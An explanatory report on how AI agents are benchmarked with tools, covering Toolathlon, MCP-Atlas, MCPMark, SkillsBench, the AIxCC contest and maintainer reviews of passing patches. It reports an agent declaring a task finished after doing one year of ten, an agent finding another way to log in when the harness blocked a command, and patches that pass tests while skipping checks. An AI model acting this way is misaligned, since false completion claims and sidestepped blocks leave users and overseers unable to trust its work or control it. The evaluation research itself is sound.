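Toolathlon's scripts check the final state of a task, regardless of how the agent reached it. In one task, the correct final state has ten accurate records, no sample entries and four emails to the right people. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 had to record a software team's work items in Notion. The script checked for 116 rows, but there were only 91 because the agent hadn't looked through all the developers' files.

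The hard part of the personnel task is connecting the calls, none of which is difficult alone. The agent had to use the number of openings in one database to decide who should get an email from a different service, and it couldn't have finished without understanding the errors in steps 4 and 5. A test of single calls doesn't measure these skills, because it supplies the relevant information in advance and stops after the answer.

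An agent's success can also depend on choosing the right source. In an example from MCP-Atlas, a user wants the abstract of a research paper, and the start date and location of the company's most engaging advertising campaign. The agent has twelve tools but needs only three. One of the other nine reads a store of saved notes. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched those notes for the campaign, found only information about a construction company, and told the user that it had no campaign data. GPT-5 found the data in Notion and identified a three-way tie for first place, although the user had asked about one campaign.

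### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then

P = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds on 98% of single calls would complete only 67% of 20-step tasks, assuming that every step must succeed and that failures are independent. At 90% per step, it would complete 12%.

The formula assumes that no error can be repaired, but the agent in the personnel task repaired two. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success becomes

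P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right and repairs half of its errors completes 82% of 20-step tasks. An agent that gets only 90% of its steps right but repairs 90% of its errors completes the same share. An agent that gets 98% right and repairs nothing completes only 67%, although it would score well above the 90% agent on a test of single calls.

Toolathlon (Li et al.) found no significant correlation across models between how often tool calls produced errors and overall success. An error message can help a model if it explains how the tool works. Within most models, however, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them. Harder tasks probably produce more errors, so this doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures.

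The number of steps is also a weaker guide to difficulty than either formula suggests. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns models took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle group, possibly because models gave up too early on some difficult tasks, which made those tasks look short.

### Where the work goes wrong

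Most failures on MCP-Atlas occurred mainly because the model misunderstood the task, stopped too soon, or misread or misreported what it found. Bandi and colleagues had a language model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures by 20 models, and these causes accounted for 63.3%. The other 36.7% were failures of tool use, which include choosing the wrong tool, sending bad values, failing to recover from an error, and making no call at all. For Muse Spark, the top scorer at 82.2%, only 27% of failures concerned tool use, and eliminating these would have raised its score to about 87% at most.

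Fixing one weakness can expose another, because an agent that no longer stops too early reaches more of the task, where it can make different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early on about 84 of the 1,000 tasks and Opus 4.7 on about eight, but Opus 4.7 passed only 23 more tasks overall. Failures in which the model combined its findings wrongly rose from about 20 to about 52, and invented facts and errors of logic also became more common. A model judged the causes of failure, and a run can fail in several ways at once, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

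In one failed Toolathlon task, for example, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse the pop charts for every year of the 1940s. After 66 turns it had analysed only 1940, but it explained that the same steps would work for the other years and declared the task finished. In another, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to add licence information to web pages about datasets. It identified the right licence but never updated the pages, because the tool for that website couldn't make changes. It could have updated them with a short program that used the access token mentioned in the request.

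In the third failure, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the best of ten saved versions of a model, fill in a page of test results and publish everything online. It worked around faults in the evaluation code, found another way to log in when the harness blocked a command, and corrected the address after an upload failed. But it then left out the images that the results page displays, and no tool reported an error that would have prompted it to fix this.

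Failures that produce no warning are common. In MCPMark, runs that ended normally but with a wrong result made up more than half of the failures for every model, and more than 80% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. A user has to check the work to discover such an error, for example a missing record. The remaining failures, such as running out of turns, giving up, or sending calls in an invalid format, were easier to recognise.

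Success was also hard to repeat. GPT-5 solved every one of MCPMark's 21 database tasks at least once in four attempts, but it solved only 48% of them all four times. Over the whole benchmark, its average success rate was 52.6%, but it solved only 33.9% of the tasks on all four attempts.

Difficulty varied by service, with GPT-5 averaging 76% on the database tasks and 42% on the Notion tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that training data are the reason, since developers can easily simulate a local database but need real interactions to collect data on an online service. More reasoning did not help GPT-5 consistently. Its GitHub score rose from 27% at the low setting to 50% at the high one, but the setting made little difference on files and databases, and the high setting did not raise its score on Toolathlon.

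### Limits of the tests

Benchmark builders choose which tools an agent sees. Toolathlon loads only the services useful for a task, which leaves 28 to 128 tools, or 70 on average. MCP-Atlas offers 6 to 37 tools, and each task needs about four on average. An employee who has connected dozens of services to one agent may give it far more to choose from. Every MCP-Atlas task requires tools, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent would call them when it already knows the answer.

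Live services keep changing after a benchmark is released. *MCPMark* had to lock the versions of its connecting software in January 2026, partly because a new release for Notion had many bugs, but the services themselves can still change. Bandi and colleagues warn that some of their tasks could become impossible, or very easy, as access rules and data formats change. Toolathlon and *MCP-Universe* can handle facts that change, such as train times, by looking up the correct answer when they grade the task.

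Copies of services are more stable than the real ones but less faithful. A realistic Gmail inbox would need messages from hundreds of accounts, and the builders would have to reset it before every run. Toolathlon therefore uses an open-source mail program on its own machines, and runs its online shops on similar software. This allows crowded inboxes and shops with many products, though an agent may meet different problems in Gmail. *τ-bench* also uses a model to simulate customers, and the agent's score can change if that model leaves out a detail or accepts a bad answer.

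Grading by a language model adds uncertainty. In MCP-Atlas, the grader scores each expected fact 0, 0.5 or 1, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. An answer with four correct facts and one wrong one therefore passes. Bandi and colleagues repeated the grading with three different models, and the average pass rate ranged from 62.3% to 65.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with one grader and fifth with another. The 0.9-point lead at the top of the October ranking is far too small to count as a real difference.

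MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, so an agent that reported the right facts but damaged a file along the way could still pass. A script that inspects the final state could catch the damage, but only if its author thought to check that file.

Each task takes several hours of skilled work to build, so benchmarks with a separate script for each task have few tasks, which makes their scores less precise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38.6% on Toolathlon, with a margin of error of about ±8 points when uncertainty from the choice of tasks is included. The published standard deviation between runs is only 2.7 points.

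### Comparison with coding scores

These benchmarks include some software work, but much of it involves setting up and managing projects rather than writing code. In one MCPMark task, for example, the agent has to set up automatic style checks for a project on GitHub and open a pull request. GitHub tasks make up 23 of MCPMark's 127 tasks, and repository management tasks make up 33 of MCP-Universe's 231. About 22% of MCP-Atlas tasks are in its coding category, but the grader checks the facts in the agent's answer, not a patch.

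Coding ability doesn't guarantee success on the repository tasks in MCP-Universe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 12% of them, compared with 80% of the financial tasks. Luo and colleagues also tested the coding product Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode. Cursor solved 61 tasks, while the same model in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls solved 70. The difference came mainly from the web search tasks, where Cursor solved 4 of 55 and the plain loop solved 13.

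Models' coding scores seem to agree only loosely with their scores on benchmarks that require outside services. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were initially level on SWE-Bench Pro, but GPT-5 led by 52.6% to 29.9% on MCPMark and by 44.2% to 29.4% on MCP-Universe. On MCP-Atlas in December 2025, its lead was under four points. GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3 Flash by 65 points on DeepSWE but by only 13 on MCP-Atlas, where they scored 75.3% and 62.0%.

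Bandi and colleagues note that o3 Pro scored only 44.5% on MCP-Atlas, despite strong results in mathematics and coding. In 40% of its failures, it never called a tool. Those failures seem to reflect a habit of not using tools more than an inability to solve the problems, and a score on self-contained tasks wouldn't reveal that habit.

A handful of models is too few to establish a correlation, especially when the scores come from different harnesses and settings. Some of the disagreement may come from how a model reaches its tools. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) found that the same actions led to different scores through MCP than through typed commands.

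## Experiments that add, remove or repackage tools

A benchmark score describes a model with one set of tools, but people then connect the model to others, such as a company database, an internal code library, a security scanner or a file of house rules. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that most benchmark harnesses include nothing of this kind. It is an opinion article without data, and its claim that a score carries no information about work the benchmark didn't test goes too far and conflicts with its own advice to use scores to rule out weak models. But the gap it describes is real, and a more precise score wouldn't close it, because a tool's benefit depends on the model and the task.

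### When a tool changes the order of two models

Suppose two models attempt the same maintenance tasks for a company, first with only a command line and then with an added tool that searches the company's internal documentation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Command line only | With the search tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 74% | 4 |
| B | 62% | 80% | 18 |

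Model A is the better choice without the tool, but model B is better with it. Perhaps A infers the company's conventions from the code while B needs them in writing, or perhaps A seldom calls the tool. A leaderboard contains only the scores without the tool, which aren't enough to work out the scores with it.

This is an interaction, like the ones between models and harnesses. If G is a model's score with the tool minus its score without it, the interaction is the difference between the two models' gains:

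I = G_B − G_A

In the example, I is 14 points. The models swap ranks whenever I is larger than A's original lead, which was 8 points. If none of the tasks depended on the company's documentation, both gains would be about zero and A would stay ahead.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without folders of instructions written by experts. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than GLM 5.1 without the folders (41.1% to 32.7%) but lower with them (48.2% to 58.4%). The folders raised Gemini's score by 7.1 points and GLM's by 25.7, an interaction of 18.6 points.

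An interaction is harder to measure than a lead because it combines four scores instead of two. If luck in the attempts gives each score a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation is about 1.4σ for a difference between two scores and 2σ for the interaction. Microsoft advises companies to compare models with their own tools on five to ten typical tasks. With ten tasks, three attempts at each and a 50% chance of success on each attempt, σ is about 9 points, so the interaction has a standard deviation of about 18 points from luck alone. A trial of that size could show that a model can't use a tool at all, but it could easily miss an effect as large as the one between GLM and Gemini.

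### The same actions through MCP or commands

The mildest change to a tool alters only how the model calls it. Shi and colleagues made this kind of change in October 2026 in three simulated environments: a household, an online shop and a science laboratory. They wrote one list of permitted actions for each environment and presented it both as MCP tools and as typed commands. Their software translated both forms into the same internal action and carried it out with the same code, so both forms allowed the same actions.

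Whether the model Qwen3-14B does better with MCP or with commands depends on the task. It scored 20.1 through MCP and 56.7 through commands on the household tasks, but 64.4 through MCP and 59.5 through commands on the shopping tasks.

The household result is also extreme. Across the 18 comparisons (six models in three environments), commands did better in ten and MCP in eight, and the median gap was about 4 points. Four of the six models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was a coding task. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model overall, the gap never exceeded 3.8 points, so leading coding models may well be less sensitive to the form of their tools.

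In some failures, the model chose the right action, such as opening a cupboard, but wrote it in a form the software couldn't read. Shi and colleagues built a controller that keeps a valid choice fixed and has the model correct only the form. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the controller raised the household score by 9.0 points when the model acted through MCP and by 1.5 points when it acted through commands.

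*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports an August experiment that compared the two interfaces on a software task. In some runs the agent had GitHub's MCP server, which offers 44 tools, and in the others it had a shell and GitHub's command-line program. It had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. After each run, the researchers checked the repository and ignored the agent's account.

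MCP is likely to cost more because most harnesses resend the description of every tool with each request. A long list of tools therefore adds to the cost of every step.

The comparison was inconclusive. In 13 pairs of successful runs with the same model and harness, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as commands did, with a median of 0.93. Most of these configurations ran only once. When the researchers repeated the ones that used locally hosted models, the highest token count for a configuration was typically 1.5 times the lowest, and in one case 5.4 times. Variation of this size could explain nine of the 13 ratios. Of the other four, MCP used more tokens in three and fewer in one. The ratio of 29 came from a small model in Codex that repeated itself over 108 tool calls.

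Four harnesses sent all 44 tool descriptions with every request, while the fifth, Hermes, sent seven and fetched the rest when the model requested them. Successful MCP runs in Hermes used about a third as many tokens as those in the other four. That fits the expectation that resending descriptions uses many tokens, but only Hermes fetched descriptions on demand, and it differed from the others in many other ways.

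Three of 19 runs failed with each interface, so neither was clearly more reliable. But GLM-5.2 in the qwen-code harness failed all four attempts with MCP, although it could do the task with commands in that harness and with MCP in others.

An agent may also ignore the tools it has. In a companion experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached the MCP server in 21 runs but left other ways to access GitHub available. Agents used the MCP tools exclusively in only six runs and did the whole job through the shell in another six. Naming the interface in the instructions made little difference. Researchers who don't check the logs can therefore attribute results to MCP that agents achieved partly through the shell.

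Companies have other reasons to choose MCP that neither experiment measured. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) argue that MCP can limit what each user's agent may do and record every call, while an unrestricted shell exposes everything the account can reach. They ran no experiment, and their cost figures are estimates.

### Code search and debuggers

An agent with a shell can already do most of what specialised coding tools do. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested whether repackaging these abilities helps. Their plainest setup was a bare shell. Others added separate tools for viewing and editing files, a code search that accepts questions in English, or a place to write down hypotheses or notes. In another, the model wrote short Python programs instead of calling tools. Three models each attempted 65 recent GitHub issues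 ten times in each of the six setups, for a total of 11,700 attempts.

The resolve rates were similar in all six, but repeatability and token use differed. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, separate viewing and editing tools raised pass^9 (success on all nine attempts) from 2.0% to 9.4%, probably because the model sent fewer malformed commands and broken edits. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they raised it from 25.2% to 28.3%. Writing Python cut token use by 56.3% compared with the bare shell. The places for notes changed little, because the models mostly filled them with reasoning they would have written anyway.

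A tool that let the agents search in English led them to more of the relevant files, and to more irrelevant ones, but their final patches hardly changed. The tool was a second copy of the model running ordinary shell commands. Commercial products often search an index prepared in advance, which may find code that a shell search would miss, so we can't judge from this result how useful their search is.

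Debuggers are a harder test of the idea that a shell is enough. Many programmers depend on a debugger, which pauses a running program so that they can inspect the variables and step through the code line by line. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) gave agents Python's debugger instead of a shell in one experiment and alongside a shell in another. They ran two open models three times in each setup on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average resolve rates.

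| Model | Shell | Debugger without a shell | Shell and debugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

The models score the same with a shell but nine points apart without one, a gap that a leaderboard on which they tied would not show. Adding the debugger to the shell raised the scores by only 1.4 and 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

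The debugger might still have been useful if it solved different tasks from the shell. Magnuson and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds when one agent has the shell and the other has the debugger. If the shell agent solved a task in s of its three runs and the debugger agent solved it in d of its three, that chance is

1 − (3 − s)(3 − d)/9

A second attempt with the shell helped more than a first attempt with the debugger. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average success rate over all the tasks was 60.0% with one attempt using each tool and 64.7% with two attempts using the shell. For Nemotron, the figures were 60.3% and 62.7%. In a preliminary trial with one run per setup, Nemotron had done slightly better with the debugger than with the shell, and some tasks had seemed solvable only with the debugger and others only with the shell. Most of this apparent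 specialisation disappeared when three runs were pooled.

These results depend on the models' training. The training data for both models probably contained far more shell commands than debugger sessions, and training on more debugger sessions might change the results.

Earlier studies found larger benefits. *debug-gym* (2025) reported that o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were strong models at the time, resolved significantly more issues with a debugger. In *InspectCoder* (2025), a system built around a debugger passed 81.4% of function-sized tasks, compared with 76.6% when its debugger tool was removed. The model used that debugger through extra software that kept track of the program's state. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reported that when the model used the debugger directly, the share of faulty programs it repaired fell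 from 67.9% to 25.7%, well below the 58.9% it repaired with no debugger at all. The same tool therefore raised or sharply lowered the repair rate depending on how it was packaged.

Daxerer and colleagues also ran their own experiment with newer models. They planted 610 one-line faults in short programs, rewrote the programs so the models couldn't recognise them, and asked agents to name the faulty line. Sol 6.1 found 99.9% of the faults by reading the code, and access to a debugger did not improve its score. Luna 6 rose from 96.7% to 98.8% when its instructions encouraged it to run and step through the program. This encouragement increased token use 15- to 27-fold across the three models tested. When the tools were optional, the agents hardly ever opened the debugger. They ran the program on a few inputs instead, and Luna 6 still gained 1.5 of the 2.1 percentage points. The programs were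 short and came with exact descriptions, so a debugger might be more useful for a fault that appears only after a large system has been running for an hour.

### Written know-how

Some additions are only text, such as AGENTS.md, a file many teams keep in their repository with notes for agents on its structure and house style. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested such files with four agents, on SWE-bench and on recent issues from less popular projects. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by language models lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both kinds of file made runs longer and more expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness, in three Python projects, but it could rule out only gains above roughly 10 to 15 points.

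SkillsBench found much larger effects. A Skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for a type of work, often with scripts or reference material. An agent can open the folder when it seems relevant. Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks in eight fields and paired each with suitable Skills. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the Skills. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without Skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

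The two sets of results may differ because of how much the supplied text adds to what the agent could find on its own. An agent can learn most of what an AGENTS.md file contains by reading the code, but it can't learn a laboratory's procedure or the oddities of a scientific file format from a folder that doesn't mention them. The gains in SkillsBench fit this explanation. The 14 natural science tasks improved by 28.8 points and the 16 software engineering tasks by 11.6.

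The average gain probably overstates what a typical user would get, because when selecting tasks the reviewers rejected any on which the Skills made no measurable difference. Each task also came with Skills already matched to it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a paper on a new benchmark, objects that agents at work have to choose from whatever library is installed.

Skills also lowered pass rates on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some of these cases, the agent abandoned a simpler method that worked because the Skill prescribed an elaborate one. Three combinations also ran with Skills the agent had written for itself beforehand, and they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no Skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the folder it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written incorrect instructions.

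### Models joined to security software

A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Unlike a file viewer or a page of advice, it does something a model can't do by reading. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, shows what models can do when people combine them with such tools. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for fully automatic systems that find and repair security flaws.

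DARPA had held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report on its system, explains that the earlier entrants used fuzzing and related methods on simplified programs built for the contest. The new contest used real open-source projects and encouraged teams to add language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it, and that no human could intervene.

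Seven teams reached the AIxCC final in August 2025. DARPA gave their systems 54 million lines of code containing planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA's written results give 86% and 68%, which match the same counts divided by 63, so the agency may have changed its count of valid flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* adds that six were in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and that the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. A successful result cost about $152 on average.

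Nobody could have predicted this from a coding score, because a SWE-bench task begins with a report from somebody who has already noticed the fault and tests only whether a system can fix it. In the final, the systems had to find the faults first. A DARPA official told Cybersecurity Dive that the finalists had combined language models with dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs and includes fuzzing, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The teams spent $359,000, of which only $82,000 went on language models and the rest on computing.

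Nobody could have picked the winner from coding scores either. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 of credit, so all seven teams could use the same companies' models. The differences between the teams had to come largely from how they chose the models and what they built around them.

The contest results don't show how much each part of a system contributed, because DARPA compared complete systems. The final included no entry with either the models or the security tools removed.

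### The elicitation gap

A buyer wants to know how a model will perform with the buyer's own tools. A safety evaluator has to consider everybody's tools, including those of people who would misuse the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance that anyone can draw from a model and its performance in the test:

E = S_best − S_test

Other people could use the evaluator's setup or many others, so the best setup open to them is at least as good, and E can't be negative. A score from a test with few tools is therefore a lower bound on what others can get, unless luck or leaked answers inflated it. The size of E matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief has copied them, anyone who holds them can keep adding tools.

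An early study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviewed published methods for improving a finished model, such as tools and better prompts. It expressed each gain as the extra computing power needed in training to achieve the same improvement. For most methods, the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and for some, more than twentyfold.

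In 2024, METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. OpenAI's additional training after the first stage raised the success rate from 5% to 30% in the same simple harness. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had a second model choose among eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily add much once a developer has trained a model well for agent work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Each score had a margin of 6 points either way, so the real gain could also be well above 8 points.

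SkillsBench suggests that the gap can be larger than that for current models. Skills raised GPT-5.5's score in Codex from 46.8% to 66.5%, with no change to the model. The gains on some individual tasks are more worrying for an evaluator. On one network intrusion detection task, the average pass rate over all 18 combinations rose from zero to 81.5%, so anyone testing those systems without the Skill would have wrongly reported that none could do it. The task is defensive and comes from a public benchmark that selected for such effects, so the result doesn't show that the same happens with dangerous abilities.

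A common reply is that stronger models gain less from added structure, so the gap should shrink as models improve. Several results support this. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the weakest model gained the most from separate editing tools. Daxerer and colleagues cite an earlier study of disguised bugs in which letting models run and debug the program raised Qwen 3.6's score from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

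Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that already scores 99.9% has almost nothing left to gain. Li and colleagues allow for this by dividing the gain by the room that remained:

g = (score with Skills − score without) / (100 − score without)

By this measure, GPT-5.5 in Codex closed 37% of the distance to a perfect score, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, closed 5%. Even the unadjusted scores give the reply little support. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between the score without Skills and the gain in points is −0.03, practically zero. Without Flash Lite it is −0.33, a mild tendency for stronger systems to gain less. Luck would produce some of that tendency, since an unluckily low score without Skills makes the gain look bigger. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more than the smaller V4 Flash, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than Opus 4.7.

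The reply therefore seems right about structure a capable model can supply itself, such as careful editing or keeping notes. It is much weaker for facts the model never learned and for tools that do work the model can't, such as a fuzzer that runs a program a million times.

### What closed test environments leave out

The sealed environments that stop agents from copying published fixes also cut them off from online documentation and a company's own systems. An agent that fails a task because it can't look up how a library changed last month might succeed at a company that gives it internet access, in which case the benchmark score underestimates how well it would work there.

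Work also brings problems that a well-run benchmark removes. While testing MCP, Alier Forment and colleagues misconfigured one harness, so it sent the MCP server the name of a password instead of the password. GitHub refused every call. The agent still called its tools, finished part of the task and ran up an ordinary-looking bill, and only its closing message mentioned the fault. After the researchers corrected the setting, all three repeat runs succeeded. They were right to discard the faulty run, since it reflected their mistake rather than the interface. In a company, though, nobody may read the closing message, and the agent could work like this for weeks.

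Additional tools can also hinder an agent. Microsoft's article describes a workspace where a dozen extensions share the limited space in the model's context. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three Skills and by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Skills of standard length raised scores by 21.5 points, while the longest and most exhaustive ones raised them by 0.7. These figures compare different tasks, so the number and length of the Skills may not be the only cause of the differences, but they are a reason to doubt that more material always helps an agent.

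If G is what the added tools contribute and L is what faults and distractions cost, then performance at work is roughly

S_work = S_test + G − L

The published score includes neither G nor L, and either can be larger. A company may do much better than the leaderboard suggests if it connects one excellent tool, or much worse if its setup is cluttered and half-broken. Safety evaluators have less reason to count on L, because someone determined to misuse a model can correct a password, remove the useless tools and keep the ones that help.

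## Expert review of code that passed the tests

In open-source software, maintainers decide which changes go into the main version of the code, and they may reject a patch that passes every hidden test. They want a change to work, but because they have to look after it for years, they also care whether it repeats existing code, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone. Gorinova and colleagues argue that hidden tests can't detect a badly chosen abstraction or a design that doesn't fit the rest of the project.

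### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment in which four active maintainers reviewed agents' pull requests (PRs) much as they would any others. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that these projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from, although they may have recognised some of the human ones or guessed from the style.

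Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. The code was too old for the projects' automatic checks to run, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had once merged all of them. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

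adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the hidden tests count as rejected. After the adjustment, the models' average score was 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

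The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about ±13 points, which METR's own margins don't include. The gap would be about 16 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other, so a gap almost certainly exists, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person judged all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could come from a demanding project or a strict reviewer.

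The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly solve the reported problem, broke other code, or were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some rejections were about more than small matters of taste. Even when METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half of their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met that lower standard.

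METR also recalculated its time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because Verified has few long tasks. METR found weaker evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards, but it largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

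METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas human patches usually go through several revisions before a project accepts them. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study also used only one harness, and newer models have since replaced the five it tested.

### Passing patches that behave differently

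A less laborious way to look for mistakes is to compare what an agent's patch does with what the reference patch does. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* for 877 passing patches by three early agents, which had resolved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the original programmer changed while fixing the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. They then had a language model write new tests to tell each patch apart from the reference. A test counted if it passed 20 times out of 20 with one patch and failed at least once with the other. They found such tests for 29.6% of the patches.

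One of these patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates, but a user found that it also rejected ordinary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The reference patch corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the user's problem and passed the hidden tests. But it also let SymPy create points with imaginary coordinates.

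A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch may still be correct, because a bug report rarely covers every case. If someone asks the shop's sales program for a month that hasn't started yet, one patch might return a total of zero and another an error message. The shopkeeper's complaint about January gives no reason to prefer either. The reference patch may also contain changes unrelated to the issue.

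Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something else. From these results and the projects' own tests, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, enough to raise the agents' scores by about 6 points. The true share could be much higher if many of the undecided patches were also wrong. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests showed that newer agents have the same problem.

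### Passes that come from poor work

Reviewers usually see a finished patch and not the steps that led to it. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines those steps in 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks from Verified, all using the OpenHands harness.

Their software labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It merges several other successful runs on the same task into a map of routes known to work. It then scores each run on how much of a known route the run covered and how sensibly it moved from exploring to editing to checking. The software classed 122 runs, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes" because their scores fell below a cutoff. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

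The "lucky" label covers very different kinds of run. In 42 of them, the agent reached a working patch through repeated trial and error. In another 41, it made a partial fix and passed because the tests didn't cover the rest. Nineteen were short runs in which the agent never checked its work, and five explored far more than necessary. The remaining 15 took a valid but unusual approach, so they weren't lucky.

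The exact 10.7% figure doesn't mean much, because the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues chose it using a different scoring formula, as the value that best separated passes from failures on ten other tasks. The partial fixes, which make up 3.6% of the successful runs, would matter most to a maintainer. Trial and error can still produce a good patch, but it is more worrying when an agent works where tests are slow or mistakes can't be undone.

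### Security flaws in working code

Ordinary tests are especially poor at finding security flaws, since they check what a program does for normal users and not what an attacker could make it do. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 flaws found in real software. They removed the code around each flaw and had agents rewrite it from a description that says what the code should do but never mentions security. They repeated this for three amounts of removed code (the affected functions, the whole files and a larger part of the project), which gave 450 tasks. One set of hidden tests checks that the new code works, and another attacks the running program.

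Six models wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code on 89% of the tasks, but that code failed the security tests on 64% of all tasks.

In one task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that imports data from uploaded files in YAML, a common text format. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used the standard YAML reader, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates, a weakness attackers can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed.

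Wu and colleagues also found that some models reproduced the original code from memory, including its flaw. Memorisation usually raises benchmark scores, but here it could lower them.

These rates don't apply to ordinary programming. Every task comes from code where a human programmer had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and complicated fixes when choosing most of the tasks. There is also no comparison with people doing the same tasks. The gap between working and secure code also appears in other tests. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in OpenCode passed the functional tests on 93% of another benchmark's tasks and the security tests on 28%.

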